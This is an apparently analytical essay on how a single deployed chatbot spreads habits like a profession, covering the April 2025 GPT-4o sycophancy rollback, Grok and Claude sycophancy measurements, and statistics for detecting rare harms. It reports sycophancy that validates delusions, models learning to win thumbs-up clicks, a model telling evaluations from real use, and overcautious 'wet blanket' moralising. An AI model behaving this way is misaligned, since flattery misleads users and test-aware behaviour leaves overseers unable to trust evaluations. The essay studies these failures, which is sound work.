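Practitioners who pick up habits from a model become less independent of it, so their second opinions are worth less. Words are the easiest habits to track. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million scientific papers for a change after 2022. It found that 796 words surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reported that "unveil" appeared in 0.04% of titles in Scopus, a database of research papers, in 2022 and 0.26% in 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI also rose in news writing, while matched comparison words didn't.

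It is less clear whether writing as a whole has become more uniform. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study in which diversity of writing style dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release. But Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant break in vocabulary diversity in any of five disciplines. Both findings could be right, because people can vary their words and still write similar sentences.

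Much of the change in writing may be text that models wrote. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors ran at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a medical database, through a language model. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have absorbed the words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; latest version April 2026) used transcripts of 737,083 hours of podcasts to compare "delve" with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above that baseline 13 to 18 months after the launch (95% interval 22% to 63%), compared with only 9% in a general sample.

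A smaller study partly supports this finding. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found that the use of 20 words typical of AI rose overall in unscripted podcasts, while the use of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, almost the same as in the larger study, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 22 million spoken words.

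Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. The later test followed a three-minute distraction, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts.

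The podcast data suggest that the spread of a habit can reverse. By the last months of the data, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen 15% below its baseline. People had come to see the word as a mark of AI writing, and newer GPT models also used it less. A habit that nobody associates with AI would probably meet less resistance.

Human feedback may have given models these words in the first place. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers it as one of several possible causes, and Juzek and Ward tested it more directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They took a small Llama model from before and after post-training and had each version continue medical abstracts. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. They then showed people pairs of model-written abstracts on the same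 subject, one with many of the words that post-training had boosted and one with few. They recruited participants mostly from Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries.

Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is about as large as the 2-point effect in the earlier ratings example, and Juzek and Ward needed 4,039 ratings to establish it.

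The result doesn't settle where "delve" came from. Juzek and Ward had removed "delve" and other notorious words from the test in case people recognised them. In pairs with "nuanced", raters preferred the version with more of the boosted words only 46.6% of the time. Post-training also involves more than human preferences, and the experiment covered one small model. Many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022, so raters may have preferred words that were coming into fashion, and models trained on their choices may then have sped up the trend.

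## Testing an update before everyone receives it

Unlike a profession, a developer can test a change before everyone receives it, and a few thousand test conversations can reveal something about the answers all its users will get. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI checked each candidate version with offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The GPT‑4o update of that April went through these checks and still reached every user.

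### What each check can show

In an offline evaluation, the developer runs the candidate on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. Because the prompts don't change, the developer can compare an update with old models as easily as with recent ones. But the evaluation reveals a bad habit only if the prompts provoke it and the scoring penalises it. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. An answer that praises a faulty business plan could still score well on usefulness if it adds ten tips for the launch.

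Hands-on testers talk to the candidate model and judge how it comes across, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These sessions are the only check that can catch a fault nobody thought to write a test for, but they don't measure how often it occurs. If a habit appears in one conversation in a thousand, testers who hold 500 conversations have about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers also aren't in a real quarrel with a sister, so they may not see how the model responds to someone who is.

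Safety evaluations test for serious harm, and a bad result could stop a launch. In 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic answer can easily pass, because the user means no harm and no single reply breaks a rule. OpenAI was also testing for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

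The A/B test is the only one of the four that involves ordinary users with problems of their own. It can show whether they like the new version and use it more, but not whether the answers helped them, unless the developer measures that separately.

### The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory, fresher data and the new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

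Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. In the earlier business-plan example, flattery won over candour once user liking had more than a third of the total weight. Suppose liking starts at 0.25 and each of three changes adds 0.04. Any one change raises it to 0.29, where candour still wins, but all three raise it to 0.37, which is enough for flattery to win. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this, so the developer has to test the combined model, as OpenAI did.

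For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

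The offline evaluations also generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

That left the hands-on testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI needed better tests if nobody had named the problem, but it needed to give the testers more power if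 somebody had.

OpenAI's test results for the update were good, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried the model had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. One user had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The whole episode lasted around five days.

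OpenAI went back to a late-March update called GG, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. An A/B test compares a candidate with whatever is already in use, so a model can become a little more flattering with each update without any one test showing a large change. A fixed offline test that measured flattery would reveal the drift.

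### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

The central fault was that the A/B test measured approval, which was the very thing that had stopped being a good guide. The difference in approval between two versions can be written as

D = S + F + chance

where S is the part that comes from serving users better and F is the part that comes from pleasing them without serving them. If the update serves people slightly worse, so that S is −1 point, but flattery adds 3 points, the test will tend to show a gain of 2. A larger test reduces only the chance term, so it would make the developer surer of the 2-point gain and no closer to knowing that S was negative.

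OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether the result was good. That test mostly confirms that the model learned to get clicks. Choosing the most popular of several candidates makes the problem worse, because the winner is likely to have a high F.

Counting return visits doesn't solve the problem either, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually discover that the advice was bad, but many never will.

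Later that year, another developer's approval figures and sycophancy scores both rose. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" in which the company moved a growing share of its chatbot's traffic to early builds of a new model over two weeks in November. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4's sycophancy rate was 7%, while the new model's was 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't.

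xAI released it to all users anyway. The card doesn't explain the increase, and describes training the model to be less sycophantic as having worked. None of this shows that users liked Grok 4.1 because it gave in to them, since it also had a warmer and more fluent style. But anyone who looked only at the preference figure would have missed that sycophancy had roughly tripled.

### How many conversations it takes to detect a harm

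An A/B test can do much better if the developer counts harm directly. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations with the current version, or about 1 in 1,300, involve some severe harm (the rate is from a study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot), and that an update doubles this to 0.152%. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

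where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The result is about 31,000 conversations in each group. The developer should then expect around 24 harmful conversations with the old version and 47 with the new one.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so one in every 19,000 of them could supply all 62,000 conversations. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, would need 14 years to see that many patients, and would have to use the new habit with a randomly chosen half of them. A large hospital group could run such a trial on a new guideline, but not on a habit its doctors are picking up without noticing.

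Because the test exposes people to the update, about 24 more of them would come to severe harm than if everyone had stayed on the old version. But if the update went straight to 1.2 billion people and each had one conversation with it, there would be about 912,000 extra cases.

Recognising the harm is harder than finding the conversations. 62,000 conversations are too many for people to read closely, so a developer would use an automatic classifier. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful conversations but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Because harm is so rare, most of the flagged conversations will be false alarms, and the test will need about 200,000 conversations in each group instead of 31,000. Alternatively, people could check the flagged conversations, which would number fewer than 400 at the original sample size.

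Ratings can't replace this work. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations in which the chatbot occasionally undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected at first rated those conversations positively, so an A/B test that counted positive ratings could have treated the harm as a success. Even a good classifier can analyze only the transcript. A two-week test won't detect the regret someone feels six months after quitting a job on the model's advice.

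### Sycophancy tests since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT‑5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This improves on April's test because the live comparison measured sycophancy directly. But a score used in training becomes less trustworthy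 as a test, for the same reason that thumbs-up clicks did. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy occurred 18% of the time when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic trained its next models on artificial relationship conversations based on the ways people push back.

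It then gave those models a deliberately hard test, using real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. Each model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes flattery harder to avoid because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

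Anthropic does not credit the new training data for the drop, since much else had changed between the two models. Part of the drop could also come from how the conversations were chosen. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, a second attempt would probably look better on average even if nothing had improved. Still, this is a clever use of ratings, because testers can safely use a thumbs click to find conversations worth examining, even though it would be risky to use as a reward.

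xAI's more recent test may have become too easy. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate at which the model drops a correct answer for a user's wrong one is 0.04%, up from 0.01% for Grok 4.5. The company used an internal benchmark, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Grok 4.1. Rates so close to zero suggest that both models handle factual questions well under this kind of pressure. They reveal little about what either would tell someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was the other person's fault.

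OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It built a test set for this in October 2025 and made such tests part of its standard pre-release review with GPT‑5.1 in November. By March 2026 it was using simulated users who respond to what the model writes, which can reveal problems that emerge only in a long conversation. On the emotional reliance tests, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT‑5.3 Instant scored 0.992, up from 0.952 for GPT‑5.2 Instant.

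In May, GPT‑5.5 Instant did slightly worse than GPT‑5.3 Instant, but OpenAI reported that the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is reassuring only if the test was large. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 95% to 94% with the same power requires about 8,200 replies from each version. An answer can also pass these tests and still be sycophantic, because it can take the user's side in a quarrel without making them dependent on a chatbot.

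Some of the newer checks come closer to measuring harm in real use. While GPT‑5.3 Instant was in live testing, OpenAI looked for an increase in bad responses about self-harm and didn't find one. It also said it would investigate why its offline and live results differed. For GPT‑5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated before release how often the model would break its content rules in ordinary use. Its earlier research suggested that such forecasts could predict very large increases, but it is unclear whether they would catch a doubling of a rare violation.

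A developer can also replay old tasks with a new model without exposing any users to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's employees. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT‑5.6 Sol. A replay of that size on advice conversations would be nearly large enough for the calculation above, though it couldn't show how users would have reacted to the new answers.

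Offline tests have a further weakness if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use. The effect on its behaviour was modest, but a model could in principle be candid in tests and still flatter real users. Testing only for flattery could also miss overcorrection. Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising.

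### What developers haven't disclosed

Outsiders still can't check most of this. OpenAI's two accounts of the April episode omit the size and length of the A/B test, the gain in approval, the weight of the thumbs-up signal, and whether that signal is still in use. The GPT‑5 results for live traffic are only relative, so a 75% reduction in flattery could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 5%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. With more than a billion users, those rates would produce very different numbers of flattering answers.

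Smaller updates can come with less information. In its release note for a February 2026 update to GPT‑5.2 Instant, OpenAI promised answers "more measured and grounded in tone", but outsiders can't derive a rate from that description. Neither the GPT‑5 card's section on sycophancy nor the Grok 4.1 card includes a score that would have stopped the release.

Without such a threshold, the decision depends on people who are under approval pressure. In October 2025, five months after OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

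## Finding a habit after release

A developer's tests before release will all miss some habits, so someone has to notice them once the model is in use. In a profession, differences between practitioners make such habits easier to notice, often by accident. A single model offers fewer such differences, but researchers can examine it in ways that no doctor would agree to.

### What differences between doctors reveal

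Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used differences in how often emergency doctors prescribed opioids to study whether a first prescription leads to long-term use. Their patients had Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. All had visited an emergency department between 2008 and 2011 and had received no opioids in the six months before. The researchers ranked the doctors within each hospital by prescribing rate, then compared 161,951 patients of high prescribers with 215,678 patients of low prescribers.

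The low prescribers gave opioids to 7.3% of patients and the high prescribers to 24.1%. Over the next twelve months, the high prescribers' patients had 1.30 times the odds of long-term use, meaning six months' supply or more (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.37).

Emergency patients mostly see whoever is on duty, so chance largely decides whether they get a high or a low prescriber. This is a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people between treatments almost as a planned trial would. The patients of high and low prescribers did have similar diagnoses and other characteristics. If they differed only in which doctor they saw, any later difference between them must come from something the doctors did. Simply comparing patients who got opioids with patients who didn't would reveal little, because the first group was probably in more pain to begin with.

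Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in treatment gives the estimated effect of one prescription:

effect = (Yₕ − Yₗ) / (Pₕ − Pₗ)

Here Y is the share of patients who became long-term users, P is the share who got an opioid, and h and l mean high and low prescribers. Suppose 1.2% of the low prescribers' patients became long-term users (an invented figure). An odds ratio of 1.30 then implies about 1.55% for the high prescribers' patients. Dividing the 0.35-point gap by 16.8 points gives about 2%, or roughly one extra long-term user for every 50 extra prescriptions.

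If the two groups of doctors had prescribed at rates only one point apart, the same harm per prescription would have changed the outcome by about 0.02 points, and detecting it as clearly would have taken about 280 times as many patients (16.8²). If all the doctors had prescribed at the same rate, the denominator would be zero and no number of patients would be enough. Each prescription would do just as much harm, but long-term use would look like something that happens to people in pain.

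The high prescribers may also have differed in other ways, such as how much follow-up they arranged. The discovery was also slow. The paper came out six years after the last visits, when emergency departments had already been cutting back on opioids for some time. Variation in prescribing made it possible to find the harm, but someone still had to collect and examine the records.

### What disappears when everyone behaves alike

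Differences between prescribers also let a health service identify individuals. *Time trends and prescribing patterns of opioid drugs in UK primary care* covers patients with non-cancer pain from 2006 to 2017 and reports that 3.5% of prescribers had significantly higher prescribing rates than the rest. After adjusting for the mix of patients, the researchers found that certain prescribers were raising long-term use across their whole practice.

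A health service can ask doctors who stand out to explain themselves, but this method misses faults that a whole profession shares. Among the village doctors in Shandong, even the lowest prescriber of antibiotics was well above the target. Every copy of a deployed AI model follows the same policy, so the copies share every fault and none of them stands out.

Human practitioners can catch each other's mistakes without statistics. For example, a doctor who takes over a patient might ask why she is on three sedatives. A user who goes back to the same model doesn't get this check from a second practitioner.

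Developers often have a language model read transcripts, but this judge may share the assistant's errors. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) scores judges by how often they rate a sycophantic transcript as more suspicious than a non-sycophantic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four assistants judging their own transcripts scored 0.61, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.68. A different model, GLM‑5.3, scored 0.70, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.76 on the same assistants, doing better in three of the four cases. GLM‑5.3 may just be a more capable reader, and it still got about one comparison in four wrong.

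People can also lose their sense of what ordinary advice sounds like. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

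People who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people. But while people with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, the gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The effect on satisfaction is small, and they had registered that measure in advance only as exploratory. But they could not have detected the effect if everyone had used the sycophantic chatbot, because there would have been no neutral group for comparison.

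### What one policy makes possible

To find out whether a doctor gives in to assertive patients, a researcher would have to send in the same patient twice, once assertive and once meek, and the doctor would have to forget the first visit. Researchers can routinely run the equivalent test on a model. In the profile experiment described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each user's message in advance and changed only the text that came before it, so any difference between the replies came from that text or from chance. The messages covered 210 combinations of conditions. Each claim was also labelled for validity, which let the researchers distinguish between agreeing with users who were right and agreeing with users who were wrong.

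Asking the same questions twice also removes a lot of noise. If scores on a question have variance σ², and a model's scores on the same question under two conditions have correlation ρ, the difference between the two averages over n questions has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.8, a researcher needs only a fifth as many questions as with two unrelated sets.

Researchers can also study a model as it was before it learned a habit, whereas nobody can interview a doctor as they were before medical school. Every post-trained checkpoint that Yao and colleagues tested sometimes dropped a stated answer when the user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The saved base models mostly kept their answers. Without that comparison, the habit might have seemed unavoidable. Saved training outputs also let OpenAI trace the goblins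 to a particular reward.

Finally, many users meet the same fault. If it appears in one conversation in 100,000, and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation, 12,000 people will see it in a week. If 1% of them post about it, there will be 120 similar complaints, which people can recognise as one problem. The same number of mistakes spread across 600,000 practitioners would look unrelated. But people mostly post about answers they find annoying or ridiculous, so they are less likely to report flattery that works on them.

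### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

A developer can search logs for faults that nobody complains about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The earlier calculation of how many conversations an A/B test needs used this paper's 0.076% figure as the rate of severe harm, although strictly the figure measures a risk of harm.

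The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised the behaviour in the risky conversations, and the researchers used software to group similar summaries and find common patterns.

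The table gives the rates of severe risk from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of risk | Typical severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation. Claude rarely made up a story itself. More often, a user proposed one, such as a plot by colleagues, and then built on Claude's confirmation of it.

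Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user appeared to regret something they had done, such as sending a partner a message Claude had drafted. Most users in the first group still held the false belief, so they had no reason to complain.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's moral judgments or scripts, but stayed above average when users had acted on false beliefs. A developer that looked for faults only in conversations rated thumbs-down would probably miss some of the worst faults.

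This doesn't mean that Claude's training rewarded such answers equally strongly. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. Its choices hardly changed the share of disempowering replies.

The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise. Opus came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A judge that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. False alarms are again a problem because severe cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the figure for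 reality distortion. Since Claude models were judging Claude, they may also have shared some of its blind spots.

A better judge would still have only the transcript. The study treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow someone who asked about the same partner every night for months. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards have a similar weakness, because they work mainly on individual exchanges. Barnett and colleagues could follow patients for a year through their insurance records, whereas a chatbot developer has a nearly complete record of the advice but hardly any of what happened next. The lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured wouldn't appear in a transcript.

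The study also had no comparison group, so its most worrying result remains unexplained. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Risk grew even within the most affected topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the rise. If some randomly chosen users had stayed on the earlier models, the researchers could have measured how much the new models contributed.

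### Tracing a fault and trying alternatives

Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in having a single algorithm to examine. If every firm hires from one ranking, an investigator who suspects discrimination can trace the outcome directly to that ranking. If each firm has its own ranking, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. Bad advice from one model should likewise be easier to trace than a habit that thousands of doctors acquired in different ways.

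But they think perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture is that a single system may keep doing what has worked best so far and never collect the evidence that something else works better.

The argument uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. There are two options, or arms, with unknown success rates μ₁ and μ₂. People arrive one at a time, choose an arm, and see only that arm's result. They all start with the same few trial results for each arm, and they are greedy, meaning they always choose the arm with the better average so far. In a monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In a polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results.

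An unlucky start can then make an adviser permanently abandon the better option. Suppose candid advice helps 70% of people and reassurance helps 50%, but the adviser knows only the second figure. The adviser tries candour on five people, then continues with it unless its success rate falls below 50%. There is about a 23% chance that the rate eventually falls below 50%, after which the adviser never tries candour again. If four advisers ran separate trials, the chance that all four would abandon candour is about 0.3%.

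The groups in Hedden and Raghavan's model are less independent than these four advisers because they share their starting data. Even so, in simulations with 1,000 people, the combined data was less likely to point to the wrong arm when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that over a long enough period, a monoculture fails in this way more often than a polyculture.

There are several replies to the concern that a monoculture learns too little about alternatives. Google and Netflix deliberately show some results they don't expect to be best, to learn about them. A few users who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations can also generate enough information for everyone. A monoculture can also start by pooling what the separate groups know. In simulations of hiring, a pooled system chose better candidates along the way than the polyculture did, and had learned about as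 much by the end.

Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. Nothing similar forces an assistant to vary its advice, so the proof applies more directly to advice than to jobs.

The bandit model also assumes that people observe the reward that matters. A developer that learns from thumbs-up clicks doesn't observe it, so more experiments alone wouldn't help. By contrast, some doctors keep refusing to prescribe antibiotics even though this lowers their ratings, and researchers can later check how their patients did.

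### Putting variation back

A developer can deliberately create the kind of variation that arises by accident among human practitioners. The most direct way is to keep a holdback group, a random selection of users who stay on an older version of the model after everyone else has moved to the new one. Random selection makes the comparison between versions more trustworthy than a natural experiment, and the developer can continue it long after an ordinary A/B test would have ended.

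Finding enough people is easy. The gap in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured was 0.20 standard deviations, and a test with an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations needs about

2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people in each group, or 392 when d = 0.20. Two successive versions of a product would probably differ less than chatbots designed to be sycophantic and neutral. But even a gap a tenth as large would need only about 39,000 people in each group, and 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million.

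The main difficulty is keeping the groups separate. If 30% of the holdback group also use the new version, perhaps through an account at work, the measured gap might shrink to 70% of its true size, and the test would need about twice as many people. After a year of updates every ten weeks, the two groups would also be five versions apart, so the developer couldn't tell which update caused a difference between them. And if an update fixes how the model responds to suicidal users, the developer can hardly leave people on the old version for a cleaner comparison.

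A staggered release keeps no users on the old version for long. The developer updates one region first and compares the change there with the change in a region still waiting for the update. If serious complaints rise from 20 to 26 per 10,000 users in the first region and from 20 to 22 in the second, the estimated effect of the update is (26 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 4 per 10,000. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, which may be wrong if one of them has a school holiday or an election. The comparison also ends once the second region gets the update, so staggering a release over a month won't reveal a harm that takes a year to appear.

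The randomness in a model's answers is another possible source. If a model would flatter the user in half its replies to a given message, chance decides which reply the user sees. A developer could rerun many messages to find those where the model flatters in some replies and not others, then compare outcomes for users who got each kind of reply. But the stronger a model's habit, the fewer such messages there will be. On the clinical dilemmas described earlier, most models gave the same recommendation nearly every time.

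Comparing a model with its earlier versions requires no users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) sets out how to do this reliably. The first step is to compare a model with itself, because answers vary from one run to the next. Kaplan cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which one version of a GPT model changed its answer to a repeated question 2.8% of the time, and another version 7.0% of the time. If a new version disagrees with the second version on 8% of questions, that is hardly evidence of change.

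Kaplan tested the method by training two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Errors that the judge makes about both versions largely cancel out, so they matter less than in a single measurement. But the method misses a change if the judge can't recognize any of it.

Whether a tester finds a habit also depends on what they measure. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score didn't change even though particular traits had shifted. One of the models, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A developer that tested only the default setting would have missed this, and users could have seen worse answers as soon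 as someone shortened the reasoning to save money.

These comparisons also miss any habit that the earlier version already had, and outsiders may not have the earlier version to compare. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT‑5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) cites a review of 153 papers on human–computer interaction which raises the same concern, that a closed model can change while researchers are still studying it. It suggests auditing transcripts of what the model did, which at least records the behaviour before it changes.

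### Which faults come to light

A sudden and obvious fault is easier to find when many people use the same model. Many of them encounter it in the same week and can compare what they saw, and the developer knows which release came just before. Users exposed the fault in the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o within a few days.

How easy it is to find a slow, subtle fault in a model depends on whether the developer has a test for it. Putting the same fixed questions to saved versions of the model can reveal a shift of a few points that no patient would notice in a doctor. Without such a test, the fault may be easier to find in a profession, because some practitioners will change later than others or not at all, and the contrast makes the change visible. Users of one model have no such contrast because they all get the change at the same time.

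Uniformity matters most when the harm comes long after the conversation. Barnett and colleagues needed doctors who behaved differently and records of what later happened to their patients, and American medicine already had both. A developer has to create them by keeping a holdback group for long enough and asking people how things turned out. It could then have better evidence than Barnett and colleagues did, because it can assign people at random. Without this follow-up, the developer may not learn of the harm, since someone who loses a friend after following a chatbot's advice may blame the friend.

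## Reversing a habit and keeping some variety

A developer that finds a harmful habit can change one policy, which is usually quicker than persuading a whole profession. But the change may remove the habit only in some situations, and some users may want the old version back.

### Feedback for emergency doctors

In 2016 Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, tried to get its emergency doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. From January to May it offered lectures and self-study, and 96% of the doctors took part. After that, colleagues in each department sent round monthly charts of anonymised prescribing rates. *Opioid Safety Initiative Associated With Decreased Emergency Department Opioid Prescribing* (Kene, Bhopale and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2.6 million visits to the system's 21 emergency departments between 2014 and 2018.

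The programme covered every doctor, so there was no control group. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ

Y is the prescribing rate in month t, t₀ is the month the programme took effect, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. b is the earlier trend, c is the immediate change in the rate, and d is the change in slope. Prescribing was already falling by 0.069 percentage points a month. It then dropped by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.0) and went on falling by 0.135 points a month.

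Over the 31 months after the training, the old trend alone would have lowered prescribing by about 2.1 points. The fitted lines show a fall of about 7.6 points, which leaves roughly 5.5 points attributable to the programme.

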